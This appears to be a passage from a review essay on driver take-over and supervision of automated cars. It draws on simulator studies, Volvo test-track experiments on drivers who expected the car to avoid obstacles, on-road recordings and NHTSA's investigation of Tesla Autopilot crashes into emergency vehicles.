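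Mole and colleagues systematically varied how urgently drivers needed to take over. Twenty staff and students of the University of Leeds sat with their hands loosely on the wheel while a simulated car drove round a bend at about 18 mph. In every trial the steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift, with no warning. Participants took control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. Each did 192 trials of 15 seconds, with 28 kinds of failure. In the most severe, the car would have left the road after 2.2 seconds if nobody had acted, and in the mildest after nearly 20.

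Mole and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results. With nothing else to do, drivers took over with an average margin of 0.33 seconds plus 0.36 seconds for every second they had available. For the four failures that the researchers repeated most often, the line gives these averages:

| Time until the car would leave the road | Time the driver took | Time left when she took over |
|---|---|---|
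| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

Drivers used about two thirds of any extra time to respond later, and the rest added to their safety margin. All of the extra time would have gone into the margin if they had reacted after a fixed delay, and none of it if they had waited until the car was within a fixed time of the edge. A result between the two is what one would expect if drivers act once small signs of error have added up.

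The participants coped well, leaving the road in only nine trials (0.25%). In about 14% of trials the participant had not yet taken over when the trial ended, but the drift in these trials was slow and the car was still in its lane, so counting them as non-responses would badly overstate the problem.

In half of the trials, participants also had to count target letters in a stream of speech. This reduced their safety margin by about 0.1 seconds and made their steering corrections about 12% weaker. The effect was small, but Zhang and colleagues had found almost none for listening tasks. Mole and colleagues then used their model to predict what untested drivers would do. When the car was 2 seconds from leaving the lane, as it might be if the steering stopped turning on a bend, the model predicted that 1.3% of failures would end off the road without the listening task and 4.4% with it. Mole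 and colleagues regard these as best-case figures because their participants expected a failure in every trial. When they added the 1-second delay that Zhang and colleagues attribute to surprise, the model predicted that more than 75% of failures on typical rural and motorway bends would end in a lane exit.

The results also bear on Liang and colleagues' idea of a car that predicts how long its driver will need to take over. About 61% of the variation in Mole and colleagues' predictions came from differences between the same person's responses, and about 35% from differences between people. A car that knew its owner's average exactly would therefore still be wrong much of the time. It might do better by predicting from her current state, such as where she is looking.

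Paula and colleagues tested a system limitation rather than a malfunction. Their simulated Level 2 car drove faultlessly for 8.7 km along a winding country road, then reached a bend that needed more steering force than regulations allow. The car drifted into the oncoming lane, where a vehicle was 2.75 seconds from a head-on collision with it. A warning appeared 0.35 seconds after the car crossed the centre line, too late to help. The researchers based this behaviour on road tests of a Volkswagen and a Tesla.

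One participant had been steering by hand throughout. The other 31 all left their lane and spent an average of 1.91 seconds and 40 metres on the wrong side of the road. They reacted quickly, beginning to move their hands 0.37 seconds after the car touched the line. But 29 had their hands on or between their knees and needed another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and begin to steer. Drivers who knew such systems and had read about their limits did no better than the others.

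Nobody kept to the lane, but that is understandable. The car had followed every earlier bend correctly, and the participants had little sign that this one would be different until the car reached the line. To prevent the drift, they would have had to distrust the car on every bend and steer pre-emptively, which would have made the automation useless. Paula and colleagues conclude that people are generally unsuitable as monitors if they must spot a hazard by comparing where the car is going with where it should be going.

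### Supervising the car, or keeping it as a backup

The highest rate of non-response comes from a study in which the car gave no warning and the participants had a second task. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) tested 91 university students on drives of under 3 minutes in a desktop simulator. All of them also worked on a memory task on a laptop beside the screen, and they were not told which task to put first. A fallen tree appeared in the road after about a minute, and a stalled motorcycle after about two. The automation did not detect either obstacle and would have driven straight into both.

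Two groups of 13 drivers supervised a Level 2 car, one with hands off the wheel and the other with a hand on it. Ten of the hands-off drivers (77%) did not respond to the tree, though they had about 5 seconds, compared with two of the hand-on drivers. A gap this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 such experiments. The two groups looked away from the road for almost the same share of the time (76% and 74%), so a hand on the wheel seems to have helped people act without making them watch more. Some of the hand-on group's responses may have been accidental, because the researchers counted any unusual steering or braking input as a response and a resting hand can move the wheel.

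In the hands-off group, ten drivers failed to respond to the tree but two failed to respond to the motorcycle, although drivers had only about 2 seconds to react to it. This is the first-failure effect, and it appeared after a single obstacle. Those two drivers still let the car drive into the motorcycle a minute after it had failed to detect the tree.

Another 51 students drove themselves, and the car took control only when an eye-tracking camera judged that they had looked away for too long. In some versions, it took control only if it also predicted that it would leave the road or hit something. These drivers looked away from the road 54% of the time, compared with 75% for the supervisors. Cabrall and colleagues counted 3 of 102 encounters (3%) in which the drivers failed to notice or try to avoid an obstacle, compared with 16 of 52 (31%) for the supervisors.

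The comparison is less favourable to the backup than those percentages suggest. Drivers with a backup still hit the obstacle in 45 of the 102 encounters. In 19 of these collisions the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. Another 18 came from malfunctions in how the system's parts worked together. In five more the experimenter had not observed whether the driver was aware of the obstacle, so the true share of non-responses could be as high as 8%. The figures also come from different sources, steering and pedal recordings for supervisors and the experimenter's notes for the backup.

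The 12 students who drove with no automation hit nothing. They were doing the same memory task and looked away 53% of the time, about as much as the drivers with a backup. Inattentional blindness therefore cannot fully explain the supervisors' failures, because the obstacles were conspicuous enough for distracted manual drivers to avoid. The backup kept drivers more engaged than supervision, but with the backup as built, they did worse at these two obstacles than drivers of an ordinary car. A system that takes control from a distracted driver creates its own take-over problem when she looks up and wants control back.

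### What simulators leave out

Participants in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, and Cabrall and colleagues accept that people rarely take the same risks there as on a road. The students in their experiment earned points on the memory task and lost nothing by hitting a tree, so some of the ten who did not respond may have been concentrating on scoring points. Others may have been unsure whether they were allowed to intervene.

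A simulator may slow drivers' responses or speed them up. Mole and colleagues' simulator did not move, so their drivers could not feel the car begin to drift, which may have slowed them. But there was no traffic and little to look at except the road, which may have made them faster than drivers on real roads. Liang and colleagues compare Zhang and colleagues' average of 2.72 seconds with an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 take-overs that four manufacturers recorded in real cars. The people in those cars were presumably testing them and watching for trouble, so the gap does not show that simulators exaggerate ordinary drivers' delays.

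Short drives cannot reproduce the months of uneventful use in which Lee and See would expect trust to build up. Cabrall and colleagues' students had used their car for one minute when it failed to detect the tree. Their lack of response is weak evidence about trust earned through experience, though they may have trusted the car too much from the start. Owners also see their cars make small mistakes, which may teach them where the limits are, whereas the simulated cars made no mistakes until they failed completely.

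Participants also expect something to happen because they know they are in an experiment. In Mole and colleagues' experiment, something went wrong in every trial. This should make simulator drivers more vigilant than owners on a familiar commute, so the results probably understate how often a first silent failure would surprise drivers. On a test track, researchers can let participants drive for half an hour without incident and then put one real object in the road.

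## Test-track experiments: drivers who expected the car to avoid the crash

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three experiments at AstaZero, a test track near Gothenburg. In these experiments, 106 Volvo Cars employees supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour and then encountered an obstacle in its lane. The car gave no warning. In two of the experiments it also did not brake, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

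These drivers were supervising a Level 2 system that had reached one of its limitations, so they received no take-over request. Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch, a gap between what the driver expects the automation to do and what it does.

### Half an hour without a mistake

The car was a Volvo XC90 with test software that kept it in its lane and at a constant distance from a robot-controlled lead car. Both cars drove at 70 km/h, slowing to about 50 in some bends, and there was no other traffic. Two test leaders sat in the back, one of them as a backup driver. They spoke to the participant only to collect ratings of sleepiness and mood.

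After 30 minutes the cars went round a bend and over a crest, and the obstacle came into view about 11 seconds away. Roughly 3 seconds later the road straightened and the lead car hid the obstacle again. The lead car swerved round it with only 20 metres to spare, leaving the participant's car about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, from a crash. The obstacle was either a balloon car, a soft dummy for testing emergency brakes, or a full garbage bag. The researchers counted any contact as a crash.

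Three seconds is short but was enough time to avoid the obstacle. A driver who began to brake one second after the lead car swerved could still have stopped in time by decelerating at about 4.9 m/s², and the oncoming lane was empty, so drivers could also steer into it. All 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle steered round it, and only six also braked.

The researchers changed the instructions, the reminders and the car's own behaviour from one experiment to the next:

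| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Did the car brake? | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short briefing | None | Balloon car | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual | Watch the road | Garbage bag | No | 5 |
| 3 | 60 | 30-minute class with videos | Watch the road; for half the drivers, also hold the wheel | Balloon car or garbage bag | No | 16 |

### Little guidance and no reminders

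In Experiment 1, the researchers tested how people behave when given a near-perfect car and little guidance. The briefing described "a self-driving car" that could handle the whole route, and asked participants to supervise it and leave their phones alone. The test leaders also told them to keep their hands off the wheel.

The drivers' attention soon lapsed. Everyone looked away from the road at least once for more than 2 seconds, a common threshold for dangerous distraction. Eleven of the 30 looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, and one spent 39.6 seconds looking at the centre of the steering wheel. Another was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. After the car stopped by itself, a test leader asked this driver to press the brake, but the driver pressed the accelerator.

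The researchers had programmed the car to start braking 2 seconds before it would reach the balloon car. Only one driver had begun to steer by then. Five more steered afterwards, and two of the six later did not know they had steered. Drivers who reported no impulse to act most often explained that they trusted the car. The car stopped in time, so we cannot tell from Experiment 1 how many of them would have let it crash.

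### A manual and attention reminders

For Experiment 2 the researchers disabled the braking and took two precautions. The 16 drivers read a manual explaining that the car's sensors had limitations and that they were responsible for safety and had to supervise continuously, as in normal driving. An assistant in the back seat watched each driver's face on video. If the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, or mostly looked away for 12 seconds, the assistant triggered a message on the dashboard. After 7 seconds the message came with a red icon and the car slowed gently.

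Halfway through the drive, the car drifted slowly into the left-hand lane. Six drivers did nothing, and the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds. Fifteen minutes later the car reached the garbage bag, which five drivers hit.

The crash rate after the drift was 31%, slightly higher than in Experiment 3, where nothing had gone wrong beforehand. In Cabrall and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, the first obstacle seemed to put people on their guard. Victor and colleagues suggest that experience of one kind of failure may not carry over to another, or that 15 trouble-free minutes were enough to restore trust. Drivers who sat through the drift also saw the car correct its own mistake, which might have encouraged them to wait the next time.

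### Training and hands on the wheel

The 60 drivers in Experiment 3 received very clear instructions. All of them had half an hour of training, in most cases in a classroom between a day and two weeks before the drive. The instructors told them that the system did not detect objects on the road. The training also covered a scenario very close to what later happened on the track, in which the car fails to detect an obstacle and the driver must brake or steer round it.

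Half of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. If they let go for more than 5 seconds, a message appeared, and after 10 seconds the car also played a sound. This was stricter than the European rules of the time, which required a first warning after 15 seconds.

| | Hit the balloon car | Hit the garbage bag |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to watch the road | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

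Sixteen of the 60 crashed, 9 of the 30 with the hands-on-wheel rule and 7 of the 30 without it. These groups are too small to prove the rule useless. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a crash rate 16 percentage points lower with the rule to one 29 points higher. The overall figure of 28% is also imprecise, since with a sample of 76 the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%.

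Not everyone followed the rule. Seven of the nine drivers in this group who crashed had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision, and 28 of all 30 drivers had them there shortly afterwards. The two who did not were probably both among those who crashed. If so, 7 of the 28 drivers who complied crashed (25%), which is no better than the crash rate without the rule.

### Whether they saw it

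The title of the original paper, which continues "Incorrect Prediction Despite Eyes on Threat and Hands on Wheel", rather firmly rules out inattention, the simplest explanation for the crashes. The evidence is a little more mixed.

For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos of all 76 drivers from Experiments 2 and 3 and noted when each one showed surprise, touched the wheel, steered and braked. All but one looked at the road without interruption for the last 2 seconds. So the drivers who crashed were looking toward the obstacle at the end, when it was in full view.

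The drivers who crashed had been less attentive beforehand than those who did not. In Experiment 3, six of the 16 crashers glanced away at least once in the last 5 seconds, compared with three of the 44 drivers who avoided the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues, which found that about 70% of the crashers had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Still, nobody crashed simply because they were looking elsewhere at the time.

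The drivers who crashed may also have looked at the obstacle without seeing it, which is called inattentional blindness. Ten of the 21 said they had not noticed the obstacle before the lead car swerved, and an eleventh was unsure, although their eyes had been on the road when the obstacle first came into view. These drivers had 3 seconds of usable warning instead of 11. But inattentional blindness does not easily explain why a driver who has just noticed a car in her lane fails to steer in those 3 seconds.

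All but one of the 76 drivers showed a visible sign of surprise, such as a changed expression or a stretched neck, which Pipkorn takes as an indication that they were aware of the obstacle. One person coded all the videos, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The median sign of surprise came about 7.5 seconds before the obstacle, around the time the lead car hid it again.

Interviews with the drivers who crashed suggest more clearly that they expected the car to avoid the crash. One driver who hit the garbage bag had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". Of the 16 who crashed in Experiment 3, 11 said they realised too late that they had to act. Three said they had realised it early, which is harder to explain.

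Gustavsson, Victor and colleagues (2018) analysed these interviews in *What were they thinking?* According to the figures that Pipkorn and colleagues quote from this paper, 95% of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. About three quarters of the drivers who avoided the obstacle said that they were uncertain or had not expected the car to act. Drivers who have just crashed may well prefer to say that they were relying on the car. Still, the answers fit both what the drivers did and the predictive-processing account of Engström and colleagues.

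### High trust, with and without a crash

After the obstacle, each driver rated how far she had trusted the car to handle the situation, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The crashers averaged 6.24 and the others 3.84. Pipkorn and colleagues sorted the 76 drivers by their ratings:

| Trust in the car to handle the situation | Crashed | Avoided the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| High | 21 | 25 |
| Middle | 0 | 4 |
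| Low | 0 | 26 |

Only high-trust drivers crashed, but more than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Predicting a crash for all of them would therefore have been wrong more often than right.

High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same time, a median of 7.57 and 7.34 seconds before the obstacle, but high-trust drivers acted later. Among drivers who had their hands off the wheel, those with low trust put them on it 2.40 seconds before the obstacle, and those with high trust 1.23 seconds before. The median low-trust driver began to steer 1.91 seconds before the obstacle, which is about 37 metres at 70 km/h. The median high-trust driver began 1.10 seconds before, or about 21 metres.

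Much of this delay comes from the drivers who crashed. Pipkorn and colleagues counted drivers who never steered as having acted at the moment of impact. About half of the crashers never steered, and a third never touched the wheel. High-trust drivers who avoided the obstacle steered only slightly later than low-trust drivers, so the 0.8-second delay was not spread evenly across trusting drivers.

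It is unclear why some trusting drivers crashed and others did not. Those who crashed showed surprise later, but the difference did not meet the strict threshold that Pipkorn and colleagues had set to account for multiple comparisons. They suggest that the drivers who avoided the crash were still following the lead car's movements closely, while the others were watching only in a general way and had to start judging distances again when the obstacle appeared. This would fit with the low attention that Tivesten and colleagues found among drivers who crashed. It would also mean that the same drivers both trusted the car too much and monitored the road poorly.

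The drivers had understandable reasons for trusting the car. Several said they felt safe because it held its lane and its distance so well. One pointed out that it had always braked for the lead car, and that the obstacle was directly in front. Their trust shows the low functional specificity that Lee and See describe. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, cite a simulator study by Itoh with a similar pattern. Some drivers who saw adaptive cruise control slow down behind cars that were coming to a stop concluded that it would also brake for cars that had already stopped.

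### What the precautions achieved

The attention reminders worked as designed. Drivers who received them in Experiment 2 never looked away for more than 8 seconds, and the median share of glances longer than 4 seconds fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. They looked away more often than the drivers without reminders (664 times an hour against 566), but more briefly. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers in the two experiments with reminders had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in Experiment 1.

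We do not know how many crashes the reminders prevented, because the only drivers without reminders were those in Experiment 1, and their car braked for them. Those drivers were monitoring so badly, with one asleep, that the crash rate without reminders would probably have been well above 28%. The results therefore support the conclusion that reminders are insufficient, but not that they don't help.

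Everyone in Experiment 3 also attended the training class, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. The nearest comparison is with the drivers in Experiment 2 who met the garbage bag after reading only the manual. Five of those 16 crashed, compared with four of the 15 who had attended the class and met the same bag without having to hold the wheel. Victor and colleagues conclude that half an hour of faultless driving can override what people have learned in a classroom. This fits Bainbridge's doubts about classroom learning without practice.

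Holding the wheel did not make drivers steer earlier either. Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel began to steer 1.31 seconds before the obstacle, and those without this rule began 1.58 seconds before it, a difference that could easily be chance. In a simulator study by Cabrall and colleagues, drivers did respond more often with a hand on the wheel, but they were also doing a memory task, and some of those responses may have been accidental.

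Having a hand on the wheel may matter more when the problem is the steering itself. If the car suddenly turns the wrong way, a driver already holding the wheel can resist almost by reflex, without losing time raising her hands from her lap. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. The researchers made drivers hold the wheel if they had ignored reminders to look at the road, and more of them intervened successfully. When the car is heading straight for an obstacle, the wheel does nothing unusual, so the driver feels nothing wrong.

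### The same obstacle after a take-over request

In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) repeated the cut-out with the balloon car on the same track, but with a car that appeared to be Level 3. In this Wizard-of-Oz set-up, a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car while participants read, used their phones or played with a tablet. After 30 minutes the car sounded a tone, displayed "Autopilot ending" and gave them 6 seconds to press two buttons on the steering wheel. Once they had, a voice told them to drive the car.

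Sixteen participants got the request to take over 18 seconds before the balloon car, and 17 got it 9 seconds before. Another 15 had only adaptive cruise control, which kept the distance to the car ahead while they steered. All the participants were Volvo employees, as in the earlier experiments.

All 33 drivers who received a request took over, and none of the 48 drivers crashed. Those who received a request looked at the dashboard after about 0.8 seconds and had a hand on the wheel after 2.7 seconds, whether the request came earlier or later. They switched off the automation after 4.4 seconds on average with the later request and 5.0 seconds with the earlier one. Two drivers needed a second attempt because they had pressed beside the buttons or released them too soon. A third driver, in the group with 18 seconds, had a phone and a notebook with her and both feet up on the seat, so she had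 to rearrange herself first.

In this design, unlike in many simulator experiments, the request came before the hazard appeared. Even the later request left 6 seconds before the lead car swerved, by which time the drivers generally had control of the car and their eyes on the road. In Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment, 44% of drivers crashed. Those drivers had only one second less than the later request allowed here, but they also had to deal with overtaking cars, whereas on the track the lane beside the obstacle was empty. The track results therefore don't establish that 9 seconds is enough in traffic.

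Drivers who got the early request also slowed down a little before the obstacle and steered more smoothly than drivers using cruise control. Those who got the later request steered somewhat more abruptly than the cruise-control group.

Of the 30 supervising drivers who met the balloon car, 8 hit it, compared with none of the 33 who met the same obstacle after a take-over request. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 500 experiments. But the researchers did not assign people at random between the two studies, which took place some years apart. The request also changed several things at once, including prompting drivers to look up and removing any doubt about who was driving. Pipkorn and colleagues stress the second effect, arguing that once drivers had taken control, they understood that they had to deal with the obstacle themselves.

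The cruise-control group supports that reading, because these drivers had no request and still avoided the balloon car. All 15 said they had noticed it before the lead car swerved, while about half of the supervising drivers who crashed said they had not. The cruise-control drivers had to watch the road because they were steering. Of the 15 supervising drivers who had to rest their hands on the wheel while the car steered, five hit the balloon car. These groups are small, but the results suggest that steering keeps a driver involved in a way that touching the wheel does not. If so, losing physical control does matter, a point that Merat and colleagues' definitions leave open.

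This doesn't mean that a take-over request would have saved the 21 drivers who crashed. The researchers knew where the balloon car was and timed the request accordingly. On a real road, the car would need to detect a hazard hidden by the vehicle in front, or learn of it from another source, and a car that could do that might as well brake itself.

A related experiment used roadworks instead of an obstacle. In *Automation aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues had 17 people drive through a zone of cones three times, once in manual driving, once after a short period of automation and once after a longer one. The take-over request came 5 to 6 seconds before the lead car changed lane and revealed the cones. Nobody crashed, and after automation people began to steer earlier than in manual driving or at about the same time, although with slightly higher speeds and accelerations. Repeating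 the drive must have helped. Pipkorn acknowledges that this event was less critical and more expected than the garbage bag, so the request cannot fully explain the result. In a later doctoral thesis based on four experiments, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), Pipkorn found that everyone who received a take-over request managed to respond to it.

### Telling drivers to expect more or less

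If expectation causes the late response, changing what drivers expect should change how they respond. Russell and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute came close to testing this in a study for the US road-safety regulator. They recruited 96 members of the public and trained half of them to expect a highly capable steering system that would need help only "in rare circumstances". They told the other half that they would probably have to intervene. Half of each group then drove a car that matched the description, and half drove one that did not. The less capable system wandered from side to side in its lane and could not manage bends alone.

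Participants first drove for about 45 minutes on public roads. On the test track they followed other cars at 40 mph, and on some laps the researchers invited them to send text messages or watch a video. On the seventh lap, each driver faced one of two hazards without a warning. For half of the drivers, a hidden safety driver steered the car over the edge of the lane. For the others, the car in front swerved away and revealed another car that had braked from 40 to 20 mph.

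Drivers trained to expect a capable system had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, both on public roads and just before the surprise, whatever the system's actual capability. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to roughly 9. Expectation and capability together also affected where people looked. With the capable system on the test track, drivers told it was capable spent about 6 percentage points more of their time looking away than those told it was not.

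Neither training nor capability affected how quickly drivers dealt with the surprise. Thirteen of the 96 drivers had not reacted when the experimenter stepped in after 6 seconds. Several drivers who met the slow car left the braking to the cruise control. They were attentive, and told the researchers they wanted to "see what the car would do".

This is only weak evidence against the expectation account, even though people with different expectations responded equally fast. The training told the two groups different things about how well the car would steer but nothing different about braking, so it did not vary the expectation that mattered for drivers who came upon a slow car. The 45 minutes on public roads may also have replaced whatever the training had suggested. Russell and colleagues cite a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems in which drivers given a wrong description of cruise control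 gradually worked out what it really did.

Waiting was also less of a mistake in Virginia than in Gothenburg. The cruise control in the Virginia study could slow the car for a vehicle moving at 20 mph, so drivers who expected it to cope were right. Attentive drivers in both studies chose to wait and see whether the car would slow down, and in Gothenburg this ended in a collision.

After the surprise, drivers looked away less, particularly while a video was playing, and were more likely to hold the wheel. Their trust ratings did not fall significantly, and rose over the whole session. Drivers became more careful without reporting less trust in the system, which illustrates why Lee and See separate trust from reliance. But the published ratings were about the steering, and for half of the drivers the surprise did not involve steering.

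### Objections to the Volvo experiments

All the drivers in the Gothenburg experiments worked for Volvo. The researchers excluded test drivers and anyone who worked on driving automation, but the remaining employees may still have had more faith in a Volvo than ordinary buyers would. They may also have known more about the limits of driving automation, and we cannot tell which effect is stronger. All the employees in the take-over-request experiment avoided the balloon car, so any extra faith in the car did not make them crash when they were clearly in charge. It might still have made supervising drivers more willing to rely on the car.

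After Experiment 2, drivers who had hit the garbage bag remarked that this was a controlled test and that hitting the bag was probably not dangerous. Two of the five said they had actively decided not to intervene. This is a serious objection to applying the results to public roads, because letting a test car run over a bag shows little about what a driver would do at 70 km/h with a real car ahead. There were also test leaders in the car and no other traffic, and the balloon car did not look real.

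Perceived safety does not explain all the crashes, however. The drivers with cruise control met the same harmless balloon on the same track, and all 15 steered round it. Most of the drivers who crashed in Experiment 3 said they had realised too late, not that they had chosen to hit the obstacle. I think only a few of the 21 crashes were deliberate, but the interviews do not allow an exact count.

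The researchers' choice of words may have undermined their own training. They told participants that they were studying people's experiences during "autonomous driving", and one of the messages in Experiment 3 called the system "Autopilot". Participants had learned in class that they must watch for objects, but the staff then described the car as driving itself. Buyers of real cars get similarly contradictory messages, so this may make the experiment more realistic, but the 28% reflects both the technology and how the researchers presented it.

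The trust ratings have a different weakness, because drivers gave them after the event. Drivers may have inferred their trust from what they had just done, so that those who grabbed the wheel rated it lower and those who sat still rated it higher. Disappointment does not seem to have distorted the ratings much, since the drivers who crashed rated their trust about as high as the drivers in Experiment 1 whose car had stopped in time (both about 6). Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not as proof that trust caused the crashes.

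Another limitation is that the car drove almost perfectly. Assistance systems that wander in their lane or stop steering in bends force drivers to correct them, and Pipkorn and colleagues expect these drivers would steer more often and trust the system less. The results therefore apply best to very good Level 2 systems, which have become more common since 2018.

As of late 2026, no independent team seems to have repeated the supervised cut-out experiment with ordinary car owners. The 28% figure still comes from one research group's tests of 76 employees of one company on one track. A more realistic version would be hard to run because the features that make the obstacle unconvincing, such as the soft target and the empty road, are there to protect participants.

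## Evidence from public roads and crash investigations

Researchers film people using automation in ordinary traffic, and investigators reconstruct crashes. The films contain few emergencies, and researchers cannot create them by putting obstacles in front of unsuspecting drivers on public roads. Crash investigations leave out drivers who reacted in time.

### Two months with a Level 2 car

In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) lent cars for 6 to 8 weeks to 30 commuters around Salt Lake City who had never used Level 2 automation. The cars were Teslas, Volvos, Nissans and a Cadillac, and cameras recorded the driver, the road and the dashboard. On one randomly chosen day each week, the participants had to drive without automation. The video coders covered the automation display with tape so that they would not know whether the driver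 was using automation.

Most studies of this type compare automated driving with the stretches that drivers chose to drive themselves. In this study, people using automation looked more tired and sent more text messages on that comparison, but neither difference was statistically significant when automated driving was compared with the automation-free day. Only listening to the radio was more common with automation than on that day. This is probably because drivers switched the automation off in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks, when they would also have put their phones away.

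Drivers handled their phones more with each week, whether or not the car was steering. Among those who received warnings from the car, the warnings became more frequent, which Cooper and colleagues take as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. But 29 of the 30 participants had cars that warned them when they put too little force on the steering wheel, and only the Cadillac checked the driver's eyes. The increase is therefore better evidence that drivers held the wheel more loosely than that they watched the road less. Some received several warnings a minute and treated them as a nuisance, silencing them with a light push on the wheel.

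This is encouraging, but the participants had clean driving records, an hour of supervised practice and a camera pointed at their faces. The researchers recorded visible activities, such as texting and yawning, but not where people looked. The study had 30 drivers, only 12 of whom were left to code in week 8, so it could also have missed moderate differences.

A driver may look attentive and still notice less, because vigilance can fade without any phone use or yawning for a camera to record. Biondi, Horrey and Donmez (2023), in *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, summarise an on-road study of a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac. Drivers' vigilance declined more in Level 2 driving than in manual driving, by an amount that varied between cars.

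### Take-over requests in real traffic

Level 3 cars are so rare that nobody has comparable recordings of their owners. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) report in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems, citing cost, weak demand and narrow operating conditions. Without such recordings, researchers use Wizard-of-Oz vehicles, and for safety they mostly study take-overs without an immediate hazard.

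Among the on-road studies reviewed by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, one by Eriksson and colleagues found that drivers responded faster than people in simulators, and two others found that drivers became faster over repeated rides. But Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten found on public roads that drivers took at least 15 seconds after a takeover request before they watched the road ahead as much as in manual driving. That is longer than the 10 seconds that UN rules require a Level 3 car to allow. A driver can therefore respond in time and still not be watching the road as much as in manual driving when the car's responsibility ends.

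For their own experiment, Bazilinskyy and colleagues recruited eight professional driving assessors, who train Dutch driving examiners. Each sat in the back of a Renault Espace behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road, while a professional driver, hidden by a partition, drove through real traffic jams. An experimenter triggered takeover requests with a concealed keyboard. Requests were either non-urgent (an orange screen and a chime) or urgent (a red screen), and some came at random.

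Over an average of 73 minutes each, the assessors received a total of 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, about one every seven minutes. Four of the urgent requests were escalations of non-urgent ones. The assessors also took control 43 times without a request, often because the car had left a large gap and they worried about annoying the drivers behind. The numbers depended partly on which experimenter was at the keyboard.

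The assessors thought aloud as they drove. The researchers used a language model to sort the transcripts into themes, then checked the quotations against the recordings. Most of the assessors never stopped supervising and kept checking their mirrors, although the rules allowed them to look away. One said that "hands-off, brain-off" did not work for him. When a request came for no visible reason, they searched for one, and one assessor wondered what he was doing wrong. Drivers who are looking for the cause of a request have less attention for the traffic. A request that states its reason might therefore help them understand the situation sooner during a take-over.

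These eight people were skilled supervisors, so their behaviour does not show how car owners behave. Several recognised this, and one put his alertness down to professional habit. Speaking their thoughts aloud probably also kept them alert, and frequent requests may have contributed, since it can be easier to keep watching than to switch back and forth every few minutes. Nothing they did could affect the car. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a survey by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues of ordinary drivers who were new to Level 2 automation. With prolonged use, these drivers reported doing more things unrelated to driving and feeling less uncomfortable about not watching the automation closely. Cooper and Strayer worked on both this survey and the Utah video study, but the two sets of results agree only loosely, because the videos showed phone use rising in manual driving too.

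An automated car can also surprise people without making a mistake. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving*, drove 20 people along motorways near Eindhoven in a similar car while they watched animal videos. Participants described moments of surprise although the car was driving correctly and never asked them to take over. Dong and colleagues use Carsten and Martens's distinction between a car that does something unexpected and a car that fails to do something expected. The participants mostly experienced the first kind of surprise, which a person can feel as a jolt or a lane change, whereas the drivers who hit the garbage bag in Gothenburg experienced the second.

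### Parked fire engines and Tesla's Autopilot

The largest collection of real crashes comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In August 2021 it opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, after several cars hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier accidents.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes 16 crashes in which cars using Autopilot hit emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, all on motorway-type roads. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. A car at 110 km/h travels about 244 metres in that time, which is enough to stop gently. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver braked or steered away between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, although all 11 cars had detected hands on the wheel. Only two drivers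 had received an attention alert in the last 5 minutes. In most of the 16 crashes a forward collision warning sounded immediately before impact, and on average Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact.

None of these drivers received a take-over request. The cars had not detected the problem earlier and gave at most a collision warning, which came too late to use. Most of the drivers had also passed the car's attention check, which measured force on the wheel. This matches the test-track result that holding the wheel does not make drivers act sooner.

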